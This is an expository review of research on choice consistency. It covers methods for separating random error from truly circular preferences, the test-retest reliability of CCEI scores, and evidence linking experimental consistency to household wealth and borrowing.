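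The test can also fail people whose choices are inconsistent only because of random error. In his 2021 paper, Birnbaum describes someone with one fixed ranking who errs on 10% of the A-and-B questions, 10% of the B-and-C questions and 30% of the A-and-C questions, and therefore chooses the better option 90%, 90% and 70% of the time. The adviser whose rationality Regenwetter and colleagues questioned had the same choice rates, so he may also have had one fixed ranking and made more errors on the third pair.

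### Separating true preferences from errors

To address this, Birnbaum looks at whole patterns of answers and measures error separately. In his *true-and-error model*, a person has fixed preferences during a short session and makes independent errors around them. The experimenter asks each question twice in the session, with other questions in between. If the error rate on a question is $e$, the two answers disagree with probability $2e(1-e)$, because they differ only when exactly one is an error. Someone who reverses her answer 18% of the time therefore has an error rate of 10%.

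Once the error rates are known, the experimenter can calculate how often each true pattern of preferences would produce each pattern of answers, then find the mixture of true patterns that best fits the data. Birnbaum illustrates this with invented data from 200 rounds, 71 of which show the same circular pattern of choices. The data satisfy the triangle inequality, but no mixture of transitive rankings plus errors comes close to fitting them. A model in which the person has circular preferences in about two-thirds of the rounds, with error rates of around 20%, fits almost perfectly.

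His method also doesn't need to assume, as Regenwetter and colleagues did, that each answer is independent of the others. Birnbaum checked their data and found that 15 of the 18 students had given more similar answers in rounds that were close together than in rounds that were far apart. The students' preferences, or their way of judging the gambles, had apparently drifted during the experiment.

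On Tversky's gambles the two methods agree. Birnbaum and a co-author estimated that only about 1% of 327 people had truly circular preferences over one set of three gambles. Other gambles catch more people. Birnbaum's later experiment used gambles with three equally likely prizes, such as:

| Gamble | Prizes in pounds | Average |
|---|---|---|
| X | 15, 15, 3 | 11.00 |
| Y | 10, 10, 10 | 10.00 |
| Z | 27, 5, 5 | 12.33 |

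Gamble X pays more than gamble Y two times out of three, Y pays more than Z two times out of three, and Z pays more than X five times out of nine. Anyone who always picks the likelier winner will choose X over Y, Y over Z, and Z over X without making an error. Birnbaum asked 22 people each question 60 times over 30 sessions. Most were consistent with transitive preferences, but seven showed significant evidence of circular ones at least part of the time. Fourteen changed their true preferences between sessions.

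These results suggest that circular preferences are real but uncommon and depend heavily on the options. Other researchers had designed the gambles to produce circular preferences, so seven in 22 is not an estimate of how common they are in everyday life.

The true-and-error model can't distinguish a slip from a deliberate change of mind within a session. It would assign high error rates to Agranov and Ortoleva's students who alternated between two lotteries on purpose. It also doesn't show why people err, because it doesn't separate misreading, forgetting, bad arithmetic and pressing the wrong button, all of which Birnbaum lists as causes.

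### What response times add

Choice frequencies alone can mislead us about what a person prefers. Suppose a diner chooses fish over steak 60% of the time. If she likes fish slightly better on most evenings but steak far better on the rest, she may value steak more on average.

*Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2021) uses response times to infer preferences from noisy choices. People usually decide faster when one option is much better than the other, so a quick choice suggests a strong preference. Suppose a diner chooses repeatedly between fish and steak, and an analyst counts how often each dish was chosen within one second, within two seconds, and at each later cut-off. If fish is ahead at every cut-off, the diner prefers it on average, however the noise is distributed. If steak leads at the early cut-offs and fish overtakes it only later, the analyst can't tell which dish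 the diner prefers.

The method gives a strict test for circular choices. The adviser's majority choices are circular, but the alumni centre can't be closer than the library on average while the library is closer than the coffee shop and the coffee shop is closer than the alumni centre. If her response times reflect the distances, at least one of the three pairs must fail the stopwatch condition. If all three pass, no fixed set of average values can explain the circle.

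Alos Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2024) applied this idea to two existing datasets and found that a substantial proportion of transitivity violations reflected truly circular preferences. They say that no model with transitive preferences and noisy choices can account for these cases. Choice frequencies can't show this much, but the conclusion depends on people choosing faster when their preference is stronger. Someone may instead decide quickly because she uses a rule of thumb, like picking the option more likely to win, or slowly because the numbers are hard to add up. The finding also concerns a proportion of violations, which are only a small part of all choices.

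### Shuffling a shopper's purchases

None of these methods works on ordinary shopping records, because a shopper almost never faces the same prices and the same needs twice. In *Are Consumers (Approximately) Rational?*, Cherchye and colleagues (2023) ask only whether a shopper's choices respond to prices consistently at all. Their test starts from the assumption that she chooses at random, whereas most tests assume she is rational until her choices show otherwise.

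They begin with her actual consistency score. Then they shuffle her purchases, so that the way she divided her money in March might be paired with October's prices, and score her again. They repeat this many times and count how often the shuffled record is at least as consistent as the real one. If this happens in fewer than 5% of shuffles, they reject the idea that her choices had nothing to do with prices.

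Shuffling a shopper's record breaks only the link between her purchases and prices. Unlike a simulated household that buys a little of everything, the shuffled record keeps her habits, including which goods she never buys.

The test still can't separate noise from bias. A shopper who responds to prices in a steady but mistaken way, perhaps because she always misjudges the large packet, can easily pass. A shopper who fails may be choosing at random, or the test may have too little power. This is a concern with supermarket records, where Chen and colleagues found choices more random than in experiments.

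### Whether the famous anomalies are mistakes

Behavioural economics rests largely on patterns that seem too regular to be noise. One of the best known is the *common-ratio effect*. Most people prefer a guaranteed $3,000 to an 80% chance of $4,000. When both chances are divided by four, many of the same people prefer a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000. Under expected utility theory, anyone who prefers the $3,000 option in one pair should prefer it in both.

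But noise can produce a lopsided pattern here as well. Dividing the chances by four also divides the difference in expected utility by four, which makes errors more likely in the second pair. Suppose someone prefers the safer option in both pairs and, on the usual logistic model of error, chooses it 80% of the time in the first. She will choose it only about 59% of the time in the second. She will therefore switch from safe to risky 33% of the time and from risky to safe 12% of the time, a nearly three-to-one imbalance even though her preferences haven't changed.

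McGranaghan and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Common Ratio Preferences from Common Ratio Effects Using Paired Valuation Tasks*, asked 900 people for valuations instead of choices, because errors in a valuation can go up or down and so, under common assumptions, average out. The valuations gave no evidence of a systematic common ratio preference, although the same people showed the common ratio effect when they had to choose. This casts doubt on much of the older evidence, but not on studies in which a clear majority switched to the riskier option, because this kind of noise can push choices toward an even split but not past it.

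Budget experiments give similar results. Dembo and colleagues compared their investment data with data from a version in which people knew all the odds. With known odds, most of the departure from expected utility theory came from breaking GARP or choosing dominated gambles, which left little for the standard alternatives to the theory to explain for the vast majority of people. Departures were more systematic with unknown odds. In that case, 28.6% of people scored above 0.9 on expected utility, compared with 50.0% on the better of two more flexible models, one of which allows for a dislike of unknown odds.

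Another approach is to ask people whether they stand by their choices. In *When Choices Are Mistakes* (2022), Nielsen and Rehbeck had participants say, with money at stake, which rules of rational choice they wanted their decisions to follow. The participants then chose between lotteries, and when their choices broke a rule they had endorsed, they could reconsider. Many changed their choices to fit the rule. This is good evidence that they saw the violations as mistakes, although some may have just wanted to look consistent once they saw the conflict. It is weaker evidence about whether the mistakes were random, because a person can make the same mistake every time and still regret it.

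Noisy thinking can cause systematic errors. Enke and Graeber (2023), in *Cognitive Uncertainty*, asked people how sure they were that their decision was the best one for them. Those who were less sure responded less to differences in probability and gave answers closer to the middle. Someone like this might treat a 5% risk as if it were 12%, and a 95% chance as if it were 85%. She would overpay for insurance against small risks year after year, even though she has no stable preference for either error. Dividing violations into random noise and stable bias is therefore a simplification.

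Oprea (2024) makes the most radical claim of this kind in *Decisions Under Risk Are Decisions Under Complexity*, arguing that much of the classic evidence on risky choice reflects the difficulty of the task. He asked people to value ordinary lotteries and also sure payments described like lotteries. For example, if ten of 100 boxes contain $25 and the rest are empty, the lottery pays whatever is in one random box, while the sure payment is the average of all the boxes, $2.50. People misjudged the sure payments in much the same way as the lotteries, and those who made larger errors on one tended to make larger errors on the other. Attitudes to risk can't explain the errors on the sure payments, because those payments involve no risk.

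In a comment on the paper, Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues (2025) object that most participants made errors on the questions that checked whether they understood the instructions. Those who made none mostly valued the sure payments correctly, but still showed the familiar pattern with lotteries. Someone who mistakes a disguised payment for a lottery will naturally value it like one. The objection is strong but perhaps not decisive, because leaving out everyone who got a check question wrong also leaves out the people who find such tasks hardest, and Oprea's explanation is about them. Still, the comment makes it hard to argue that complexity explains the whole pattern.

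### Why the difference matters for cost

Suppose one option is worth $d$ more than another to the person choosing. In the logistic model she picks the worse one with probability $1/(1+e^{d/s})$, where $s$ measures how noisy her choices are. Her expected loss is

$$\frac{d}{1+e^{d/s}}.$$

She errs often when the options are almost equally good, but loses little each time. A mistake loses her more as the gap $d$ between the options grows, but she hardly ever makes one when the gap is large. Her average loss per choice is greatest, at about $0.28s$, when $d$ is about 1.28 times $s$ and she errs 22% of the time. If $s$ is £1, her average loss is 5p when the gap is 10p, 28p when it is £1.28, and 3p when it is £5.

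Now suppose she also has a bias that makes the worse option look £3 better than it is. With a true gap of £2 and the same noise, she picks the worse option 73% of the time instead of 12%. Over 100 such choices she loses about £146, compared with £24 from noise alone. With the bias and no noise, she would lose £2 every time.

Random errors can still cost her a lot despite this bound. They don't cancel out, because each one loses her money and none earns it back. The bound also applies only to a choice between two options. If she has to find the best of 50 insurance plans and the other 49 are equally inferior, the worst-case loss in the same model rises to about $2.1s$, more than seven times as much. And $s$ may grow with the stakes. Someone whose judgement is off by £1 in a supermarket may be off by £1,000 on a mortgage, and could then lose up to £280 on average in a single choice between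 two lenders. The loss from bias is limited too, because a £3 bias will rarely make her accept an option that is £20 worse, so a small bias can cost her less than large random errors.

The formula also assumes that the person has one true ranking and that every departure from it is an error. The adviser chose the alumni centre over the library 20 times out of 30, but she walked to the nearer building every time and lost nothing. The logistic model counts the other ten choices as mistakes and puts her average loss at $0.23s$ per meeting.

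## Checking that a consistency score describes the person

Suppose a woman scores 0.80 in a budget experiment in March and 0.95 in August. If most people's scores change this much, we learn little about a person from one score, and it will predict her savings poorly even if consistent people save more. A stable score can also be useless if it only describes how she handles one kind of task. Before linking consistency to wealth or health, researchers need to know whether people score similarly when retested and whether their scores carry over to other decisions.

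### How noise weakens a correlation

*Reliability* is the share of the variation in people's scores that comes from real differences between them. If each score is a true value plus an independent error, then

$$\text{reliability} = \frac{\text{variance of true values}}{\text{variance of true values} + \text{variance of errors}}.$$

To estimate *test-retest reliability*, researchers test the same people twice and compare their scores. Reliability ranges from 0, where the first score doesn't help predict the second, to 1, where it predicts the second perfectly. At 0.5, the best guess for someone's second score is halfway between their first score and the group's average. If the average is 0.94, someone who scored 0.80 the first time will probably score about 0.87 the second time.

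Errors spread the scores out without making them move with anything else, so they weaken every correlation. Statisticians call this *attenuation*:

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \times \sqrt{\text{reliability}_X \times \text{reliability}_Y}.$$

Suppose the true correlation between consistency and some outcome is 0.30, and the two measures have reliabilities of 0.3 and 0.5. The observed correlation will be about 0.12. A study needs about 85 people for an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.30, but about 580 to detect the observed one. A small study that finds no link may therefore have missed a real one.

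The formula is only approximate for the CCEI because it assumes that errors are unrelated to true values. Nobody can score above 1, so errors can only lower a perfectly consistent person's score.

### Testing the same people twice

Economists who use consistency scores rarely report their reliability. *On the reliability of individual economic rationality measurements* (Nitsch, Lüpken and colleagues, 2022) measured it by asking people online to divide imaginary money between themselves and their best friend at changing exchange rates. In the main study, 148 people made 40 of these decisions in each of three formats (a graph, a slider and a list of five options), then repeated all the decisions. The CCEI's test-retest reliability was between 0.43 and 0.52, depending on the format. Scores from different formats agreed less well, at about 0.4, although the underlying decision was the same. Five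 months later, 97 participants came back, and reliability over that gap was 0.51.

Nobody in these experiments had money at stake, which may have made people careless. But Nitsch and colleagues also reanalysed five published datasets and found similar or lower values. They compared two halves of each person's decisions in the Dutch panel studied by Choi and colleagues and got 0.50. The other four datasets gave 0.18 to 0.48.

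The Dutch figure probably understates the reliability of the full score, because each half contained only about 12 decisions. Longer tests are usually more reliable, and the standard correction for length would raise 0.50 to 0.67. But that correction is designed for scores that average many answers, whereas the CCEI depends only on the worst circle. In Nitsch and colleagues' own experiments, going from 20 decisions to 40 also didn't clearly improve reliability. A value between 0.5 and 0.7 seems a reasonable guess for the full score.

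The CCEI's dependence on the worst circle may also explain why it repeats so poorly. Echenique's *On the meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index* (2021) cites a finding by Opatrny that low values often come from a single choice. Someone who misreads one screen in March and none in August can get two very different scores. The Houtman-Maks index should be less affected, because one bad choice lowers it by only one observation. It was sometimes more reliable than the CCEI, but its reliability in the Dutch data was only 0.16.

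Nitsch and colleagues attribute the low reliability mainly to how little their participants differed, since most were quite consistent. One of their arguments is that letting people revise ten choices from each block of 40 improved neither their consistency nor the reliability of their scores. This is weak evidence that slips didn't cause the low reliability, because people could revise only a quarter of their choices and could make new errors while doing so.

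They also argue that a person's scores varied little between measurements, typically by about 15% in the longer tests. But that isn't small for this index, because 15% of a score of 0.9 is about 0.13, and the standard deviation across people in Chen and colleagues' experiment was 0.09.

The remedy depends on which explanation is right. Researchers should measure each person more often if people make too many slips, and use harder tasks if people hardly differ. Nitsch and colleagues suggest using time pressure or stress to bring out differences. Small true differences would also limit how much of the gap between rich and poor households consistency could explain.

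### Correcting for measurement error

Researchers can partly correct for attenuation if they have measured people more than once. Suppose each extra point of true consistency goes with £1,000 more in savings, and the score has a reliability of 0.5. A simple regression of savings on the score will give about £500 per point, because half the variation in the score is error.

With two scores $X_1$ and $X_2$ for each person, a researcher can use one as an *instrument* for the other. She estimates the effect on savings $Y$ as

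$$\frac{\text{cov}(X_1, Y)}{\text{cov}(X_1, X_2)}.$$

If the errors in the two scores are independent, they drop out of both covariances on average, and the estimate returns to £1,000. The correction is too small if the errors are shared. For example, someone who misunderstands the graph will misread it both times, so her confusion will look like part of her true consistency. Testing people on different days and in different formats helps reduce shared errors.

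Gillen, Snowberg and Yariv (2019), in *Experimenting with Measurement Error*, developed techniques to correct for measurement error and applied them to repeated surveys of Caltech students, who earned money for their answers. They replicated three classic experiments and found that the results changed substantially once they allowed for error. Stango and Zinman (2020), in *Behavioral Biases are Temporally Stable*, measured 25 behavioural biases three years apart and found that such corrections can also change how stable a trait looks.

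Noise can also make a false link look real. Gillen and colleagues point out that measurement error makes statistical controls imperfect. Suppose intelligence raises both consistency and savings, and consistency itself has no effect on savings. A researcher who adjusts for intelligence using a seven-question test will remove only part of its influence, and some of the rest will show up as an apparent effect of consistency. To fix this, she has to correct the intelligence score for noise as well.

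### The same shoppers in an experiment and a supermarket

Even a perfectly reliable score from an experiment might not apply to ordinary life, so Chen and colleagues scored the same supermarket customers on both their investment decisions and their meat and vegetable purchases.

The 1,055 customers' consistency scores averaged 0.941 in the experiment and 0.946 in the supermarket. The similarity is misleading, because simulated random choosers averaged 0.635 on the experiment's budgets and 0.847 on the supermarket's. At the 5% level, the shuffling test described earlier classed 77% of customers as approximate utility maximisers in the experiment but only 23% in the supermarket. Customers who passed in the experiment were no more likely than the others to pass in the supermarket.

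The three experiments with 302 other customers tested whether the kind of decision mattered. One repeated the investment task. In another, people divided money between themselves and a stranger, and in the third, they divided 50 yuan between ham and tomatoes. Chen and colleagues also compared supermarket scores across foods and across years.

| CCEI scores compared | People | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
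| Investment experiment and supermarket | 1,055 | −0.01 |
| Investment and sharing experiments | 302 | 0.41 |
| Investment and food experiments | 302 | 0.31 |
| Sharing and food experiments | 302 | 0.25 |
| Supermarket, different pairs of foods | 822 | −0.05 to 0.17 |
| Supermarket, different pairs of years | 938 | 0.11 to 0.19 |

The underlying correlations between experiments are higher than the observed ones. If each score has a reliability of about 0.5, as in Nitsch and colleagues' data, two scores can't be expected to correlate above 0.5 even if they measure exactly the same thing. Correcting for this unreliability would raise 0.41 to about 0.8 and 0.25 to about 0.5. These figures are rough, since Chen and colleagues didn't test anyone twice on the same task, but they suggest that the three experiments measure much the same thing.

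### Is the supermarket score just noisy?

The low correlations between years suggest that the supermarket score has a reliability of only about 0.15. If the experimental score's reliability is 0.5, a true correlation of 0.30 between the two scores would appear as about 0.08. With 1,055 people, Chen and colleagues had roughly a three-in-four chance of detecting a correlation of that size. So noise could have hidden a modest link, though probably not a strong one.

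Part of the noise comes from how the researchers calculated prices. They divided each customer's monthly spending on meat, valued at shelf prices, by the kilos she bought. If she buys beef in January and chicken in February, the price of meat appears to fall even if shelf prices stay the same. They repeated the analysis with only pork and leafy vegetables, where switching between products matters less, and the results were similar.

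Changes in taste seem to matter only a little. Customers shifted toward vegetables in spring, so a year's purchases may not fit one fixed ranking. But combining spring and autumn purchases lowered the average CCEI by 0.012, compared with 0.009 when Chen and colleagues split the same months at random. Family size didn't predict the supermarket score, which is some evidence that the low correlation isn't due to family members wanting different things.

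The result of another of their checks is harder to explain by noise. They added the assumption that demand is *normal*, meaning that at fixed prices a household with more to spend buys more of both foods. Scores based on this stricter test were much more stable, with correlations of 0.45 to 0.50 between pairs of years. Their correlation with the experiment was −0.02. A true correlation of 0.30 should have appeared as about 0.15, which a sample this large would almost certainly be enough to detect.

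But a stable score may measure something other than consistency. A family that buys less cabbage whenever it can afford more meat will fail the stricter test year after year, although it may be buying what it wants. The score would then reflect a stable taste, and we would have no reason to expect it to correlate with anything in the experiment.

### Separate skills, or skill at experiments?

Chen and colleagues suggest that consistency may consist of several skills. Shopping is a routine that people learn by repetition, while an investment experiment is a new and abstract problem. They compare this difference to psychologists' distinction between accumulated knowledge and the ability to reason about unfamiliar things.

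Some of their results fit this explanation. Customers who shopped on ten more days a month had supermarket scores about 0.024 higher, but shopping frequency didn't predict scores in the experiment. Customers who did better on a short reasoning test chose fewer dominated gambles in the experiment but were no more consistent in the supermarket. However, frequent shopping might raise the score just because a monthly total built from many trips is less erratic.

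The evidence for a distinct shopping skill is also thin. A skilled shopper should do well with both snacks and vegetables, yet the correlations between scores for different foods are close to zero. The scores are too noisy to rule out such a skill, but they don't show that it exists. Some evidence also suggests that people with one weakness in decision-making tend to have others. In *We are all Behavioral, More or Less*, Stango and Zinman (2020) found positive correlations among 17 biases in a national sample, especially after adjusting for measurement error.

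The experimental score may instead reflect skill at experiments. The most suggestive evidence comes from the food experiment. It involved meat and vegetables, like the supermarket data, but people's scores on it correlated with their scores on the investment task, which looked similar on screen. Scores on the investment task also improved with practice, from 0.967 in the first 11 decisions to 0.981 in the last 11.

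Some people seem to have used the same simple rules in different tasks. Among customers who chose near the middle of the range in the investment task when the two prices were similar, 45% did the same in the sharing task, compared with 20% of the rest. Someone who splits her budget evenly every time gets a perfect score without thinking about risk, because some utility function would produce those choices.

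To separate these explanations, researchers would need to compare people's scores in the food experiment with their scores on real purchases of the same foods. Chen and colleagues couldn't do this, because only 117 of the 302 people had matching shopping records, which covered about nine months on average. They had also recruited the 302 from customers who bought both meat and vegetables every month for two years. Such regular shoppers may differ less from each other than people in general, which would lower the correlations.

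The supermarket score looks too dependent on prices and shopping habits to be a good measure of how well someone makes decisions. The experimental score is better. It is only moderately reliable, but part of it persists for months and appears in quite different experimental tasks. If it also predicts wealth, the reason may be that low scorers do worse with unfamiliar numerical decisions, such as choosing a mortgage or a pension, which are closer to the experimental tasks than grocery shopping is. The reason is unlikely to be that they waste money on groceries.

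## Relating consistency scores to household wealth

The main evidence that consistent people are richer comes from the Dutch experiment by Choi and colleagues. The participants belonged to the CentERpanel, an online panel whose members report their assets and debts every year, so the researchers could compare people's consistency scores with their households' wealth.

### Who scored higher

CCEI scores averaged 0.881 but varied widely. Choi and colleagues found that 22.8% of the 1,182 participants never violated GARP and 45.2% scored above 0.95, a threshold Varian suggested for treating someone as close enough to consistent. Students and staff at Berkeley averaged 0.954 in an earlier version of the experiment, although they faced 50 budgets instead of 25 and so had more chances to contradict themselves.

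Choi and colleagues also compared groups, adjusting each gap for the other characteristics. The gaps below are in percentage points. The right-hand column uses the stricter score with mirrored decisions, which also falls when people choose dominated gambles.

| Comparison | CCEI | CCEI with mirrored decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 65 or over, against under 35 | −5.1 | −8.1 |
| Household income under €2,500 a month, against €5,000 or more | −3.3 | −1.7 |
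| Low education, against high | −2.6 | −6.0 |
| Women, against men | −2.4 | −1.1 |

On the stricter score, the gaps by age and education grow, while those by sex and income become small enough that chance could easily explain them. The data therefore give little reason to think that women or poorer people are worse at making decisions in general. All the characteristics together explain only about 7% of the variation in the CCEI, so most of the variation is among people of similar age, sex, education and income.

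Another 190 people started the experiment but gave up. Of these, 46% were 65 or over, compared with 20% of those who finished, so the sample may lack some of the people who found the task hardest. Choi and colleagues applied a standard correction for this and got almost the same gaps. The correction assumes that, among otherwise similar people, how reliably they answer the panel's questionnaires is unrelated to how consistently they choose. That is debatable, since a careless person might both skip questionnaires and choose inconsistently.

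### The wealth regression

Choi and colleagues compared each household's net worth with the consistency score of the person most involved in managing its money. They defined net worth as savings, shares, property and business assets minus mortgages and other debts, averaged over 2008 and 2009. They had no data on pension wealth, but they argue that Dutch pensions mostly depend on earnings and family structure, which they could adjust for. Among the 703 households with both a score and a wealth figure, the median net worth was €93,000 and the average was €164,130.

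Their main regression covers 517 of these households. They dropped 54 with negative or missing income, 74 with negative wealth, 49 whose financial manager was under 35, seven with extreme values and two with no record of education. Young people often borrow to study or buy a home, so low wealth at that age is weak evidence of bad decisions. Excluding the 74 households with negative wealth is a more serious problem. The regression uses the logarithm of wealth, which is undefined for negative numbers, so it leaves out everyone who owes more than they own. If bad decisions put those households in debt, the regression probably understates the link between consistency and wealth.

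In simplified form, the regression is

$$\log(\text{wealth}) = \beta \times \text{CCEI} + \text{other characteristics} + \text{error},$$

where the other characteristics are income, age, sex, education, occupation and family structure. The estimate of $\beta$ is 1.35, with a standard error of 0.566. The standard deviation of the CCEI is about 0.13, so a household whose financial manager scores one standard deviation higher has about 18% more wealth. If there were no link, an estimate this far from zero would turn up in only 1.7% of samples.

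The 95% confidence interval for $\beta$ is $1.35 \pm 1.96 \times 0.566$, or 0.24 to 2.46. The data are therefore compatible with anything from a negligible difference to a very large one:

| Difference per standard deviation | Low end | Estimate | High end |
|---|---|---|---|
| As a share of wealth | 3% | 18% | 33% |
| At the median of €93,000 | €3,000 | €17,000 | €30,000 |
| At the mean of €164,130 | €5,000 | €30,000 | €54,000 |

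The figures at the mean are probably too high. Choi and colleagues also ran the regression in euros instead of logarithms, which let them include households with negative wealth. This gave an estimate of about €13,600 per standard deviation, less than half of the €30,000 in the table. Its confidence interval runs from just below zero to about €27,000. The two methods can disagree because the logarithmic regression treats a rise from €1,000 to €1,200 the same as a rise from €100,000 to €120,000. Taking both results together, about €15,000 is a reasonable estimate for a typical household.

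Modest mistakes can produce a difference of 18%. A sum that earns 5.5% a year ends up 18% larger after 35 years than one that earns 5%. But the score is of little use for predicting a particular household's wealth, because it accounts for only about 1% of the variation that remains after adjusting for the other characteristics.

### Adding other explanations

Consistent people might be richer because they have always earned more, or because they are more patient or more careful. So Choi and colleagues checked whether the link between consistency and wealth weakened when they added measures related to these factors. Each row of the table compares the CCEI coefficient with and without the added measure, in the same households.

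| Added measure | Households | Coefficient without | Coefficient with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household income in 2004 and 2006 | 449 | 1.93 | 1.89 |
| Education | 517 | 1.44 | 1.35 |
| Attitudes to risk | 517 | 1.35 | 1.40 |
| Conscientiousness, on top of attitudes to risk | 517 | 1.40 | 1.40 |
| Expected chance of living to 80 | 414 | 1.21 | 1.24 |
| CCEI with mirrored decisions | 517 | 1.35 | 1.25 |
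| Error parameter from another experiment | 326 | 1.40 | 1.27 |
| Cognitive Reflection Test | 517 | 1.35 | 1.18 |

Attitudes to risk come from the participants' choices in the experiment and from survey questions about investing. Conscientiousness comes from ten statements such as "I do chores right away". The error parameter estimates how often a person chooses at random, and it comes from an experiment that von Gaudecker and co-authors ran on the same panel. The Cognitive Reflection Test has three questions with tempting wrong answers. In one, a bat and ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs $1 more than the ball, and the participant has to work out the price of the ball. Many people say 10 cents instead of the correct answer, 5 cents.

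The coefficient never falls below 1.18, and Choi and colleagues take this stability as evidence that the link between consistency and wealth reflects decision-making ability. Changing how income enters the regression also makes almost no difference. Controlling for past income is the most convincing of these checks, because wealth builds up over years and a single year's income is a poor guide to what a household has earned over that time.

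Attitudes to risk, conscientiousness and expected lifespan had no clear relationship with wealth, and adding the first two left the share of variation explained at about 18%. Controlling for measures that don't predict wealth is unlikely to change the coefficient on consistency, so the fact that it stayed much the same is only weak evidence that these traits don't explain the link. The measures may capture the traits poorly, in which case the traits themselves could still explain part of it.

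The two measures closest to general ability made more difference. Participants whose choices were one standard deviation less random, as measured by the error parameter, had 17% more wealth, and each extra correct answer on the reflection test went with 12% more, although neither result is quite significant at the 5% level. Adding the error parameter reduced the coefficient on consistency by 9%, and adding the reflection test reduced it by 13%. The second reduction is probably too small. Only 467 of the participants had taken the reflection test, and Choi and colleagues gave everyone else the average score, which doesn't separate able people from less able ones. The test also has only three questions, so it is a rough measure of cognitive ability, and controlling for it leaves some of the bias in place.

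The choice of households also changed the estimate far more than most of the controls did. Restricting the sample to the 449 households with data on past income raised the coefficient from 1.35 to 1.93, while adjusting for that income lowered it by only 0.04. With samples this small, the estimated link between consistency and wealth depends heavily on which households are included.

### Houses and savings accounts

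Choi and colleagues looked at where households kept their money to find out which decisions might produce the difference in wealth. People who scored one standard deviation higher on consistency were 4.7 percentage points more likely to own a home, in a sample where 69% did, and the share of their household's wealth in housing was 4.3 percentage points higher. More consistent people also kept somewhat less of their wealth in current and savings accounts, though this evidence is weaker. They were not clearly more likely to own shares.

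Choi and colleagues point out that Dutch tax law strongly favoured buying a home. Owners could deduct their mortgage interest, and their homes were exempt from the tax on capital income, which took 30% of an assumed 4% return on other assets. Buying with a mortgage was therefore often a good financial decision, and people who handle budget lines well may also have been better at noticing this.

Home ownership may also result from existing wealth. A household without savings or help from parents may be unable to put down a deposit and have to rent, however carefully it makes decisions. The housing regressions adjust for income but not for inheritances or family help. A preference for housing over savings accounts doesn't in itself show good judgement either, because a household that may need cash next month has good reason to keep it in the bank.

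### What the link can and can't show

Choi and colleagues conclude that consistency in laboratory choices reflects a decision-making ability that applies across areas of life and influences important outcomes. If so, they add, even quite costly policies to steer people toward better choices may be worthwhile.

The study's design doesn't support the word "influences". Nobody randomly assigned people to be consistent, and the study measured wealth over only two years, so it can't show whether good decisions came before the wealth. Wealthier people may make better decisions because they have had more practice with investments. None of the regressions adjusts for inheritances, which could affect both schooling and wealth.

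The estimate of 18% more wealth per standard deviation of consistency could be too low or too high. If the CCEI's reliability is between 0.5 and 0.7, as the retests suggest, correcting for measurement error would raise the estimate to roughly 22% to 25%. But the correction would enlarge the link just as much if it were due to intelligence or family background as if it were causal. Small samples also tend to exaggerate the results that researchers notice. With a standard error of 0.566, only an estimate of about 15% or more per standard deviation would have been statistically significant. If the true figure were 8%, a study of this size could find a significant link only by overestimating it.

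The result is still informative because wealth depends on so many things besides decision-making that 25 choices about points on a screen could easily have shown no relationship with it. The evidence makes a positive association more likely than not, but the estimate of its size is imprecise.

### Expensive loans in Iceland

In *Misfortune and Mistake*, Carvalho, Olafsson and Silverman (2024) used Icelandic bank records to study whether people take out high-cost loans because they are short of money or because they make poor decisions. Bank records avoid the errors people make when they report their own finances, and studying borrowers captures financial trouble that the main Dutch regression partly excludes.

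There was some support for both explanations. Borrowers had especially little cash just before they took out a loan. They also showed lower decision-making ability in choice experiments. The bottom 20% on that measure received 45% of the money lent, more than three times as much per person as the other 80%. Carvalho and colleagues report that the standard reasons for wanting a loan don't explain this pattern.

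The Dutch result is less likely to be a fluke because the link between experimental choices and financial outcomes also appears in another country, with better financial data. But the outcome there is borrowing, not wealth. A high-cost loan can be the best option for someone whose car has broken down and who has no cheaper credit, so the amount borrowed doesn't measure the amount wasted. Being short of money may also have affected how borrowers chose in the experiments.

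### Students in the United States and Tanzania

If consistency helps people become richer, one might also expect higher scores in richer countries. *The development gap in economic rationality of future elites* (Cappelen, Kariv and colleagues, 2023) compared students at a leading American university with students in Africa. An earlier version, *Is there a development gap in rationality?* (2014), identifies the African university as the University of Dar es Salaam, one of the best on the continent.

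Most students in both groups made choices that some utility function could explain, but the Americans scored substantially higher on consistency. The gap was much smaller than the one on a standard test of cognitive ability. One reason could be that the students tried harder in the experiment, where their choices affected how much money they received, than on the cognitive test, where their answers did not. The American students may also have had more practice with cognitive tests. Either way, the result suggests that the two kinds of score are not interchangeable.

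Comparing students in the United States and Tanzania provides very little evidence about whether inconsistency makes anyone poor. The students were selected groups who can't represent their countries. The countries also differ in schools, health care, institutions and almost everything else that affects income, and a comparison of only two countries can't separate the effect of consistency from these differences.

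### Lotteries and savings groups in Rwanda

Jacobson and Petrie (2007), in *Inconsistent Choices in Lottery Experiments*, gave 181 adults in Rwanda a series of choices between pairs of lotteries decided by a coin toss. In the low-stakes version, the first choice was between a certain 500 francs, roughly a day's wage, and an even chance of 700 or 400. The second was between 700 or 400 and a riskier 900 or 300, and the series continued up to a chance of 1,500 or nothing. Jacobson and Petrie expected a cautious person to take the riskier lottery at first, then switch to the safer one and stay with it. But 53.6% of participants switched back from safe to risky at least once, and 54.7% did so in a second series that included losses. Most participants chose between imaginary payments, but those who played the low-stakes version for real money switched back about as often.

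However, switching back isn't inconsistent under the definition used for GARP. Someone who takes the certain 500 over 700 or 400, and then takes 900 or 300 over 700 or 400, ranks the middle lottery below the other two. No answers in either series could form a circle, because people compare each lottery only with its neighbours. The pattern is odd under standard theories of risk, since someone avoids a small gamble but accepts a larger one. It may well come from confusion, but Jacobson and Petrie acknowledge that it could also be deliberate.

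The link with finances is fragile too. Jacobson and Petrie first reported that these switches were related to outcomes such as membership of savings and insurance groups and the number of bank accounts. When they later reworked the analysis, mistakes were significantly related to financial decisions only in combination with attitudes to risk. More cautious people were generally more likely to join a savings group and less likely to take out an informal loan, but this pattern was reversed among people prone to mistakes.

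Jacobson and Petrie interpret this as a sign that mistakes are associated with poor financial decisions. It could also mean that the lotteries measured caution badly in people who found them confusing. The relationship appears only in combination with another trait, in a sample of 181, so it is weak evidence until other studies confirm it.

### The missing replication

No published study appears to repeat the Dutch wealth regression in a new sample. This may be partly because null results are harder to publish. Supermarket records can't substitute for such a study, because scores based on them depend too much on prices and shopping habits. The closest studies are also not fully independent, because Silverman worked on both the Dutch and Icelandic studies, and Kariv worked on both the Dutch study and the comparison of students.

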